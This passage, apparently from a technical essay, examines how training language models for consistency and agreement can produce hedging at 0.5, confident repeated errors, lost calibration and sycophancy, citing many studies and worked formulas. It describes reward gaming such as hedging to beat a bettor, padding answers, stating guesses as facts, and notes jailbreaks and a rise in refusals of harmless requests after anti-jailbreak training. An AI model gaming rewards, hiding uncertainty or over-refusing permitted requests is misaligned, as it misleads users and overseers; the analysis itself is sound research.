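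This matters less for Burns and colleagues' purpose, because their questions had definite answers, such as whether cats are mammals, and the probe's probability only had to fall on the correct side of 0.5. Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. A forecaster needs the probability itself to be right, so the same term would do more harm in forecasting.

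A probe can also be confident and wrong. The loss is the same if the probe swaps every yes and no, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever assignment of yes and no was more accurate. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that the method can detect other prominent features of a text instead of what the model knows. Later work still uses the loss, including *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

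### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy's experiments offer the closest look at hedging in the training of a whole language model. In them, a consistency penalty produced either a good model or a useless one. The training scheme, Arbitra, sets the penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee. If the model assigns probability a to a statement and b to its negation, the profit per unit staked is |a + b − 1|/2, or 0.05 for the opening example of 0.5 and 0.6. The bettor also exploits any difference between the model's answers to the same question in two formats.

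A forecaster that always answers 0.5 gives this bettor nothing to exploit, because both kinds of bet test relations that a constant 0.5 satisfies. This made the collapse to 0.5 possible in the early runs, even though they also rewarded correct answers about facts. In the later, more stable runs, the added Brier score penalized answering 0.5 to the same statements that the bettor could bet on. Statements about invented people and places were exempt, since 0.5 is an honest answer to those. Keeping the best saved versions may also have helped.

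A further comparison separates the Brier score from the bettor.

| What the training included | Negation violation (median) | Profit from differences between formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier score and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier score alone reduced negation violations, as expected, since it pulls the probability of a statement towards its truth value and that of the negation towards the opposite one. It didn't make the model's answers agree across formats. That required adding the bettor, and the Brier score was still needed to keep the answers informative.

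Some of the consistency carried over to relations outside the training, such as transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C). The average transitivity violation was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 with the Brier score and the bettor. The reduction appeared in all ten runs, but the violations were tiny from the start, and confident answers satisfy this relation easily. Violations of conjunction, tested only in the earlier runs without the Brier score, ended at 0.069, almost exactly where they started.

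Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family. Its average negation violation fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and its accuracy on facts was 82 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the control. On a phrasing of negation that the training had never used, the median violation was 0.005, far below the control's 0.126 but well above the practically zero violation on the familiar phrasing. The model had therefore learned something about negation that carried over to new wording, but part of its improvement was specific to the wording used in training.

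In those experiments the program computed the best bet exactly. Dragonevskiy also tried a small network that had to find profitable bets among decoys, which were pairs of statements falsely presented as related. The network learned to put about 75 per cent of its stake on the genuine bets, up from about half, and the resulting model was as consistent as before. This matters because in ordinary text no one lists the related statements in advance.

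The same preprint contains a warning about reading low violations as success. It scores how informative an answer is by

1 − H(p)/H(0.5)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at p = 0.5. The score is 0 for an answer of 0.5 and 1 for complete certainty. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any of this training, even the 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the relation, which corresponds to being roughly 95 to 99 per cent sure. The questions included many about invented people and places, where nobody could be sure. SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as it should be. A hedging model would also fail this comparison, since it would be equally unsure about both.

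These results come from a small single-author preprint, and its test questions came from the same templates as the training questions. Dragonevskiy set success criteria before each experiment but kept the dated files privately rather than in a public registry. For the less stable 7-billion-parameter model, four exploratory runs with a weaker penalty or more weight on the Brier score all kept their accuracy. This is encouraging, but four runs are too few to be conclusive.

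### Making hedges costly

Scoring a model on questions with known answers is the most direct remedy, because a hedge then has a price. The noisy model from the start of this section shows how high the price has to be. Give the squared negation violation a weight of λ and the Brier score on the original question a weight of μ. An honest attempt has an expected loss of

2λσ² + μ(p(1 − p) + σ²)

and an answer of 0.5 has a loss of μ/4. Since 1/4 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)², the attempt has the lower loss when

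(p − 0.5)² > σ²(1 + 2λ/μ)

Suppose the typical error σ is 0.1. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, attempting an estimate is better than hedging as long as λ is less than 1.5 times μ. For a true probability of 0.6, hedging is better with any consistency penalty. As the penalty increases, hedges therefore replace modestly informed estimates first, and these contain much of the useful knowledge in forecasting.

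When the correct answers are known, training can also penalise abstention only where it is a hedge because the model could have answered. *TIAR* (2026) bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's attempts succeed. The reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

Another option is to require an answer with a stated confidence, then reward correctness and subtract a Brier score for the confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) recommends a repair of this kind and argues that correctness must have the larger weight. To see why, suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and the Brier score a weight of 2. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30 per cent earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model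 would score better by giving that instead.

None of these scores covers questions that nobody can answer yet, so a model might learn to give definite answers to the kinds of question that get scored and hedge on the rest.

Informativeness can be rewarded without an answer key, but a model can earn the reward by padding its answers. Chen and colleagues tried adding a reward for the number of supported claims, a reward for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's, and both together. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers.

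| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

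Rewarding detail made the answers longer and more accurate but less useful, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance fixed most of this. Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers in this comparison, probably because the formula divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with one supported claim and no others therefore scored 1/2, while an answer with thirty scored 30/31.

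*From Refuse to Richness* rewards specific content instead of quantity, using a list of points that a good answer to each question should contain. Its best reward weighted supported claims at 0.5, coverage of the list at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. Only this version improved on the original model both on the training task and beyond it. Writing the list requires knowing what a good answer would contain, so this remedy also relies on outside knowledge.

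A cruder approach is to penalise hedging phrases. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows each description a number of uncertain phrases that grows with its length. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to about 61 per cent of its original value. The allowance leaves room for occasional honest doubt, but the penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified, so a model can avoid it by stating a guess as a fact.

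Stating probability ranges would let a model distinguish two cases that look the same when it answers 0.5. A range of 0.49 to 0.51 could mean that an event is like a coin toss, and a range of 0.1 to 0.9 that the model has little idea. A check can still find violations, because a set of ranges is consistent only if some coherent forecast fits inside all of them. Ranges of 0.5 to 0.6 for an event and 0.55 to 0.7 for its negation fail, since even the lowest values sum to 1.05. But a range of 0 to 1 for everything passes every check, so training also has to penalize width. Dragonevskiy proposes a score that rewards narrow ranges and, as a counterweight, bettors who profit on questions with known answers when a range is narrower than the evidence supports. No model has yet been trained this way in the Arbitra experiments, and the claim that the ranges would settle at the right width is a conjecture.

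## How training for consistency hides uncertainty

When a model is uncertain about a question, its sampled answers tend to differ, which warns users to doubt them. Training that rewards agreement removes this warning even if the model has learned nothing, so its wrong answers look as certain as its right ones.

### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

Measuring disagreement takes some care, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in Nature that made disagreement a practical detector of invented answers. Their method samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. If pₘ is the share of samples in group m, the semantic entropy is

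H = −Σ pₘ log pₘ

If ten samples all mean the same thing, H is 0. If seven give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, H is about 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. A model that invents a scientist's date of birth will probably invent a different one next time, so a high H suggests that the model is making up its answer.

Researchers often score such detectors by their AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random right answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Semantic entropy is useful by this measure, but its scores vary. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 0.74 to 0.79 for three instruction-tuned models on four sets of factual questions. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports only about 0.51 on TruthfulQA.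 Liu also lists newer detectors that read a model's internal activations and need only one answer. Two of them have reported scores of 0.88 and 0.90, but they require access to the model's internals.

Agreement among a model's answers can also serve as a confidence level, and for some models it is accurate. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. If a base model put 70 per cent of its probability on answers that were right 60 per cent of the time, it could predict text better by shifting some probability away from them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining usually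 makes improvements this easy.

Training on rewards gives a model no such reason to stay calibrated, and many of the instruction-tuned models tested were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, was not.

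### Perfect agreement and a worse Brier score

Suppose 70 per cent of a model's samples agree on an answer to each question, and that answer is right 70 per cent of the time. The model is calibrated, and its expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Now suppose a developer trains it until all its samples agree, and the most common answers stay the same. The model is still right 70 per cent of the time, but its confidence is now 100 per cent. Its expected Brier score is

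0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0 − 1)² = 0.30

The score is worse by 0.09, yet a check that compares the samples finds no violations. In general, if the answer is right with probability p, the score worsens by (1 − p)², from p(1 − p) to 1 − p. It therefore worsens most on the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly.

Real models are more confident in some answers than in others. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with 90 per cent agreement on half of them and 50 per cent on the other half. It is calibrated on both halves. A user has time to check 500 of the answers.

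| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 90% or 50% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 300 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Errors found by checking 500 answers | 250 | 150 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 150 |

Before training, the user would check the 500 answers with less agreement and find 250 of the 300 errors, missing 50. After training, every answer has the same confidence, so the user can only pick 500 at random and would miss about 150 errors, even though the model makes no more mistakes than before.

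Training for agreement can improve calibration at first. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, although well under 100 per cent of the samples gave it. More agreement on such problems would bring confidence closer to accuracy, and would harm calibration only once confidence exceeded accuracy.

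### Measurements before and after training

Few studies have directly measured sample agreement as a confidence level before and after agreement training. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with majority votes comes close. When they trained on the votes, the gap between average reward and accuracy widened. This gap roughly measures overconfidence, because the average reward is the share of samples that agree with the majority vote.

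*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes the same change over a longer run. It reports that where the model had been guessing, with little agreement among its answers, majority-vote training led it to give the same wrong answer much more consistently. Late in training, only about 40 per cent of the rewards were accurate.

*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed numbers for confidence that a model states in words. The Qwen3 models in the study gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. One version of the training combined the majority-vote reward with a reward for stating a confidence that matched whether the answer had won the vote. The models trained on the test questions without seeing the true answers.

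The table compares the trained models with the untrained ones. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Test | Calibration error, 4B model | AUROC, 4B model | Calibration error, 8B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.383 → 0.158 | 0.703 → 0.698 | 0.338 → 0.249 | 0.651 → 0.735 |
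| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.739 → 0.595 | 0.652 → 0.574 | 0.753 → 0.450 | 0.642 → 0.744 |
| NQ (facts) | 0.859 → 0.836 | 0.705 → 0.688 | 0.873 → 0.751 | 0.624 → 0.553 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 0.831 → 0.853 | 0.703 → 0.554 | 0.822 → 0.847 | 0.596 → 0.553 |

Calibration error fell in six of the eight cases, partly because accuracy rose. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 59 to 74 per cent on AMC, which brought its accuracy closer to its high confidence. But the ranking got worse in six of the eight cases, including all four on factual questions. The models answered at most 16 per cent of those questions correctly, so most majority answers were probably wrong, and training taught the models to be confident in them. The larger model's ranking improved on mathematics, so majority-vote training doesn't always make the ranking worse.

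Some methods reward certainty itself. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) trains models to minimise semantic entropy, so the detector becomes the training target. Entropy falls whether a model learns to repeat right answers or invented ones. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as its only reward and reports better results on several mathematics and science tests. It warns that the model can be confidently wrong, but calls it well calibrated overall because confidence and accuracy are correlated. This correlation is weak evidence of calibration. A model that is 99 per cent sure when it is right 60 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent sure when it is right 40 per cent of the time, also shows a correlation but is badly overconfident. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), lists eventual overconfidence among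 the known risks of minimising entropy.

Training on true labels can also cause overconfidence, though the effect seems smaller. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training raised Qwen3-8B's overconfidence error on AIME 2024 from 0.312 to 0.362. Yu and colleagues found little change in the calibration of semantic entropy when they trained three models on true labels. They point out that such training gives every wrong answer zero reward, whether or not the wrong answers agree, so nothing stops a model from repeating the same one.

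Their remedy adds a reward for agreement only where agreement is deserved. Let Q be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let a be the share of the other samples that agree with it. The added reward is

Q·a + (1 − Q)(1 − a)

This formula gives a higher reward when other samples agree with a right answer or disagree with a wrong one. Setting Q to 1 for every answer, which treats every answer as right, gives the agreement reward from the section on consistent errors.

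Yu and colleagues' method cut Llama-3.1-8B's average calibration error across the four sets of questions from 0.173 to 0.108 and raised its average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. The method still needed the ordinary reward for correct answers. When they trained on the added reward alone, accuracy fell to about 3 per cent, because a model that is usually wrong can earn a high reward by giving a different wrong answer every time. The method also requires true labels, which developers who train on agreement usually lack.

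### Errors repeated in every sample

Even without agreement training, models repeat some of their errors in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took wrong answers from four models on science and trivia questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all the samples meant the same as the original answer. They then tested how well several detectors could tell right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC scores over the four models and two sets of questions.

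| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. An error repeated in every sample has an entropy of about zero, while right answers sometimes vary a little, so the detector often ranks the error as more trustworthy. The drops in the other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. These drops suggest that repeated errors resemble knowledge inside the model too.

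Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve, and agreement training would create more of them by turning varying errors into repeated ones.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error only 9.6 per cent of the time. Training both models on the same majority answers would presumably make them share more errors.

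Liu measured how often a model's repeated answers to a question all have the same meaning. On a sample of TruthfulQA questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 1 per cent of questions, and the instruction-tuned version did so on 28.5 per cent. Semantic entropy is zero on all such questions, so it can't rank them by uncertainty. In Liu's main test, making sampling more random by raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the share of these questions only from 40 to 38 per cent.

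These models were trained on preferences between answers, not rewarded for agreement, and the size of the effect depended on the training. One model in Liu's comparison, trained on preferences and then on verifiable answers, gave answers that all had the same meaning on only 0.5 per cent of questions. The estimates also depend on how the answers are grouped. Grouping them by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, instead of by shared words, raised the 40 per cent figure to 79 per cent.

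### Correcting confidence afterwards

If a model is 100 per cent confident but right 70 per cent of the time, a developer can correct this overconfidence by measuring the model's accuracy on some labelled questions and reporting 70 per cent instead. In the example where the Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.30, this correction returns it to 0.21.

It works there because the original model was equally sure of every answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, the original score was 0.17, and the correction again gives only 0.21. For a calibrated model with confidence c, the expected Brier score over many questions is

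c̄(1 − c̄) − Var(c)

where c̄ is the average confidence and Var(c) is its variance. The original model's confidence was 0.9 or 0.5, with an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04, which gives 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. Reporting 0.7 for everything restores the average but not the variance. The user still can't tell which 500 answers to check.

No rescaling can do better, because it computes the new confidence from the old one alone. Answers with the same confidence still tie afterward, and a rescaling that always gives higher numbers to higher confidences keeps the others in order, so the AUROC stays the same. Calibration error can therefore be low even when confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent in a text-based household game to state its chance of success. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between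 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to its actual success rate of 0.057. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. The AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

If training stops before full agreement, some of the ranking survives and rescaling can use it, but detecting it takes many samples. Suppose agreement has risen to 99.9 per cent on the questions the model knows well and 99 per cent on the others. Ten samples will all agree about 99 per cent of the time on the first kind of question and 90 per cent of the time on the second, so doubtful answers will usually still look unanimous. Telling the two kinds apart reliably would take hundreds of samples per question.

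Any correction also needs labelled data. To estimate an accuracy near 70 per cent to within 5 points, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs about 320 labelled answers. A correction with ten confidence levels needs about that many for each, or roughly 3,000 in all. The labels have to match the model and the questions. Further training can make a correction out of date. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that keeping calibration within a limit during training would require labelled questions for every saved version.

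Calibration learned on one subject may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence accurately, using true labels on mathematics problems. Its calibration error fell from 0.338 to 0.080 on AMC, but only from 0.873 to 0.730 on the factual questions of NQ. Forecasts of events in 2028 have no labels yet, so a developer would have to base any correction on events that have already happened.

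A correction can recover some of the ranking if it uses information other than agreement. Tan and colleagues' probes did this for repeated errors, but they needed training on answers labelled right or wrong. They were also less accurate when trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which introduced the training method that Zhang and colleagues used on mathematics, reports that rewarding calibrated confidence during training worked better than fitting a classifier afterwards.

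Developers who have no labels can still record the disagreement among a model's answers before training removes it. Zhang and colleagues' main method stores how often the untrained model gave each answer and rewards the trained model for stating that share as its confidence. After each pass through the questions, new samples replace 1 per cent of the record's weight, so after ten passes about 90 per cent of it still comes from the untrained model. The 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.91 on AMC and from 0.71 to 0.85 on NQ, and its accuracy also improved. But the record captures only the uncertainty that appeared as disagreement among the untrained model's samples. If that model already gave the same wrong answer every time, the method trains it to state that answer with full confidence.

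## Rewarding agreement with a model's own earlier answers

The agreement rewards discussed so far compare answers a model gives at about the same time. A developer can also compare an answer with one the model gave earlier, in the same conversation or months before, and penalise any difference. Whether this is sensible depends on what happened between the two answers.

### Why an answer might change

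Suppose a model says in March that a bridge will open by December, and a user later asks again.

| What happened in between | Example | Should the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | The user repeats the question in a fresh session | Yes |
| Irrelevant pressure | The user says "I don't think that's right" and gives no reason | Yes |
| New evidence or further thought | The contractor announces a delay, or the model works through the schedule for the first time | Not always |

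A reward that depends only on whether the answer changed penalises the model equally for taking account of the delay and for giving in to the user.

The expected-evidence relation still applies when new evidence arrives. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might move to, weighted by how likely each one is. If the forecaster gives the bridge 0.6 today and expects the contractor's next report to move that to either 0.9 or 0.3, it must consider the two outcomes equally likely.

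*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to detect one kind of bad updating without an answer key. It fits a straight line that predicts the change in a model's probability from the earlier probability. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to go higher and low ones lower, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. The slope should be zero, but a model trained on this measure could achieve that by never changing its answers.

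### What an agreement reward gives up

A hypothetical model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 60 right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 60 per cent of its errors but makes 5 per cent of its right answers wrong.

| First answer | Answer after review | Questions | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 57 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | Yes |

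Accuracy rises from 60 per cent on the model's earlier answers to 81 per cent on its later ones, but the two sets agree on only 73 per cent of the questions. A reward for agreement alone is highest when the model never changes an answer, which keeps accuracy at 60 per cent. For every 100 questions, this prevents 27 changes, 24 of which would have been improvements.

The model could also earn the full reward by giving the reviewed answer the first time, which would be right on 81 questions. But that requires learning to do the review in a single step, and leaving answers unchanged is much easier to learn. If the earlier answers are already recorded, the model can agree with them only by leaving them unchanged.

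More generally, let a be the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of errors that the review fixes, and k the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

agreement = 1 − (1 − a)c − ak

Changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers both accuracy and agreement with the earlier answer, but correcting a wrong answer raises accuracy while lowering agreement. Review improves accuracy when the initial accuracy a is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers that review corrects and k is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. In the example, this threshold is about 0.92.

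Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, derives the same break-even rule and measures the rates in small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and was then told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It could write a reply before giving a final answer, up to a limit in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. MMLU and ARC are tests of academic and science knowledge. All figures in the table are percentages, except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

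| Model, test and reply limit | First accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 96 tokens | 65.8 | 12.3 | 8.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 66.0 | 43.2 | 13.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC, 1,024 tokens | 85.9 | 49.6 | 3.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC, 1,024 tokens | 76.6 | 36.8 | 12.8 | −1.2 |

Chance could explain the two losses but not the two gains. The user's message is the same in every row and contains no evidence. With a short limit, it does little more than pressure the model, but with a longer one it also prompts the model to think again and find real errors. A developer therefore can't tell from the message alone whether a change of answer was justified.

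Adding a reward for correctness reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct final answer and w points for keeping its earlier one. If the earlier answer has a probability p of being right and the new one a probability q, changing pays only when

q − p > w

With w = 0.3, the model should keep an answer that is 35 per cent likely to be right even after finding one that is 60 per cent likely.

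### How models stick to earlier answers

Language models sometimes stick to their earlier answers even without an explicit reward for doing so. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) provided an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without working through steps. One set asked whether a number was prime, one whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and one whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is false.

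Zhang and colleagues then asked about the false claims in a new session, where the model could not see its earlier answer. ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. GPT-4, for example, now answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. The models could reject these claims but had still produced them to support an answer they had already given. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. Prompting the models to reason before answering greatly reduced the errors, but a mistake early in the reasoning could still lead to others. These models are more than three years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

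Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated the effect of showing a model its own earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability it gave to its choice. In a second prompt, they either showed the model its earlier answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice from a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. They tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

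| Condition | Changed its answer, earlier answer hidden | Changed its answer, earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice, earlier answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma much less likely to change it and raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21. The effect disappeared when the prompt said the answer came from another model, so simple copying can't explain it. In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5 per cent of the substituted answers but only 8.8 per cent of its own. It therefore kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, even though it could do the task perfectly. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their visible answers in the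 latitude test.

The same experiment found the opposite bias too. Suppose a model has confidence c in its answer and an adviser with accuracy r disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is right becomes

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

This is below one half only when c is below r, so a rational model should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own answer. Gemma switched far too often when its earlier answer was hidden.

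| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right 50 per cent of the time is guessing, so its advice should have no effect. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have.

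These two biases partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low on average when the answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high when it was visible. A reward for agreement might improve a model's results in the same way, by offsetting its oversensitivity with a tendency to keep its first answer. The model would be no better at judging which advice to take, and it would change its answer too rarely in cases where it had not been oversensitive before.

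An earlier answer can also affect answers to other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked a model a question, such as whether chess is a sport, filled in "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and then asked a different question about the same subject. Across 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the planted answer shifted the next one, although the conversation contained no request for consistency. Removing a single direction from the model's internal activations eliminated at least 83 per cent of the effect in every model. However, the main version of the test told the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey. The first answer then gives information about that person's opinions, so some of the shift may be reasonable.

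*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a related effect on moral questions: models were substantially more likely to endorse a position when it was described as their own earlier judgment. None of these experiments trained a model on agreement, but such training would probably strengthen the tendency they show.

### The case for resisting pressure

Many models also give up right answers when a user objects, a form of sycophancy (excessive deference to the user). In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) asked Llama-3.1-70B trivia questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 per cent. In this test, a model that never changed its answer would do far better than one that reconsidered.

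In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to ignore such pressure by using its own answers as targets. Their main method, which Chua and others introduced, has three steps.

1. Take a plain question, such as a multiple-choice science question, and record the current model's answer. This is the clean prompt.
2. Add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as a user's statement that they like a particular wrong answer.
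3. Fine-tune the model to respond to the altered prompt with the answer it gave to the clean one.

The method needs no correct answers. It rewards agreement only between prompts that differ by a cue the developer considers irrelevant, so it doesn't penalise a model for changing its answer in response to new evidence. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and its accuracy on MMLU questions without suggestions.

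| Model | Avoided the wrong suggestion | Accuracy without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

Resistance to the suggestions improved in all five models, with little or no loss of accuracy. A second method, which matches the model's internal activations rather than its answers on the two prompts, worked about as well. The training and test questions used the same kind of cue, so the results don't show whether such training protects against cues it never included.

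These results support a narrow kind of agreement training. The clean answer is better because the model gave it without the distraction, not because it came earlier.

### When the clean answer is a bad target

If the clean answer is wrong, the method trains the model to repeat the error under pressure. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes good behaviour on the clean prompt and could make a model consistently unsafe. If Gemma 3 4B were trained on questions it found as hard as those in MMLU, about a third of the targets would be wrong. A user's doubt might otherwise have led the model to correct some of those errors.

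The sycophancy data could hide this drawback. In training, the user always preferred an incorrect answer, so ignoring the user was never a mistake. The test of resistance also used incorrect suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have done well on it.

Irpan and colleagues applied the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get round a model's refusals. They could filter out bad targets by training only on requests that the model had refused in their plain form, but forecasts for 2028 can't be filtered in a comparable way. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But the model also answered fewer of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 89.5 to 77.9 per cent on one test and from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent on another. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this drop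 to how they chose between training runs, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help.

Target answers can also be out of date. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, and Gemini's accuracy without suggestions fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. It also avoided the wrong suggestion less often, 81.4 per cent of the time instead of 86.0. The damage seems to depend on how outdated the source model is. In their jailbreak experiments, they used answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation, and accuracy on MMLU was only half a point lower than with fresh answers.

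The same problem would arise if a developer kept a record of a model's forecasts and rewarded later versions for agreeing with it. Each improvement would create more disagreements with the record, and the reward would push the model back towards its old mistakes. Fresh targets avoid this, but the developer has to regenerate them as the model changes.

### Less pressure, less correction

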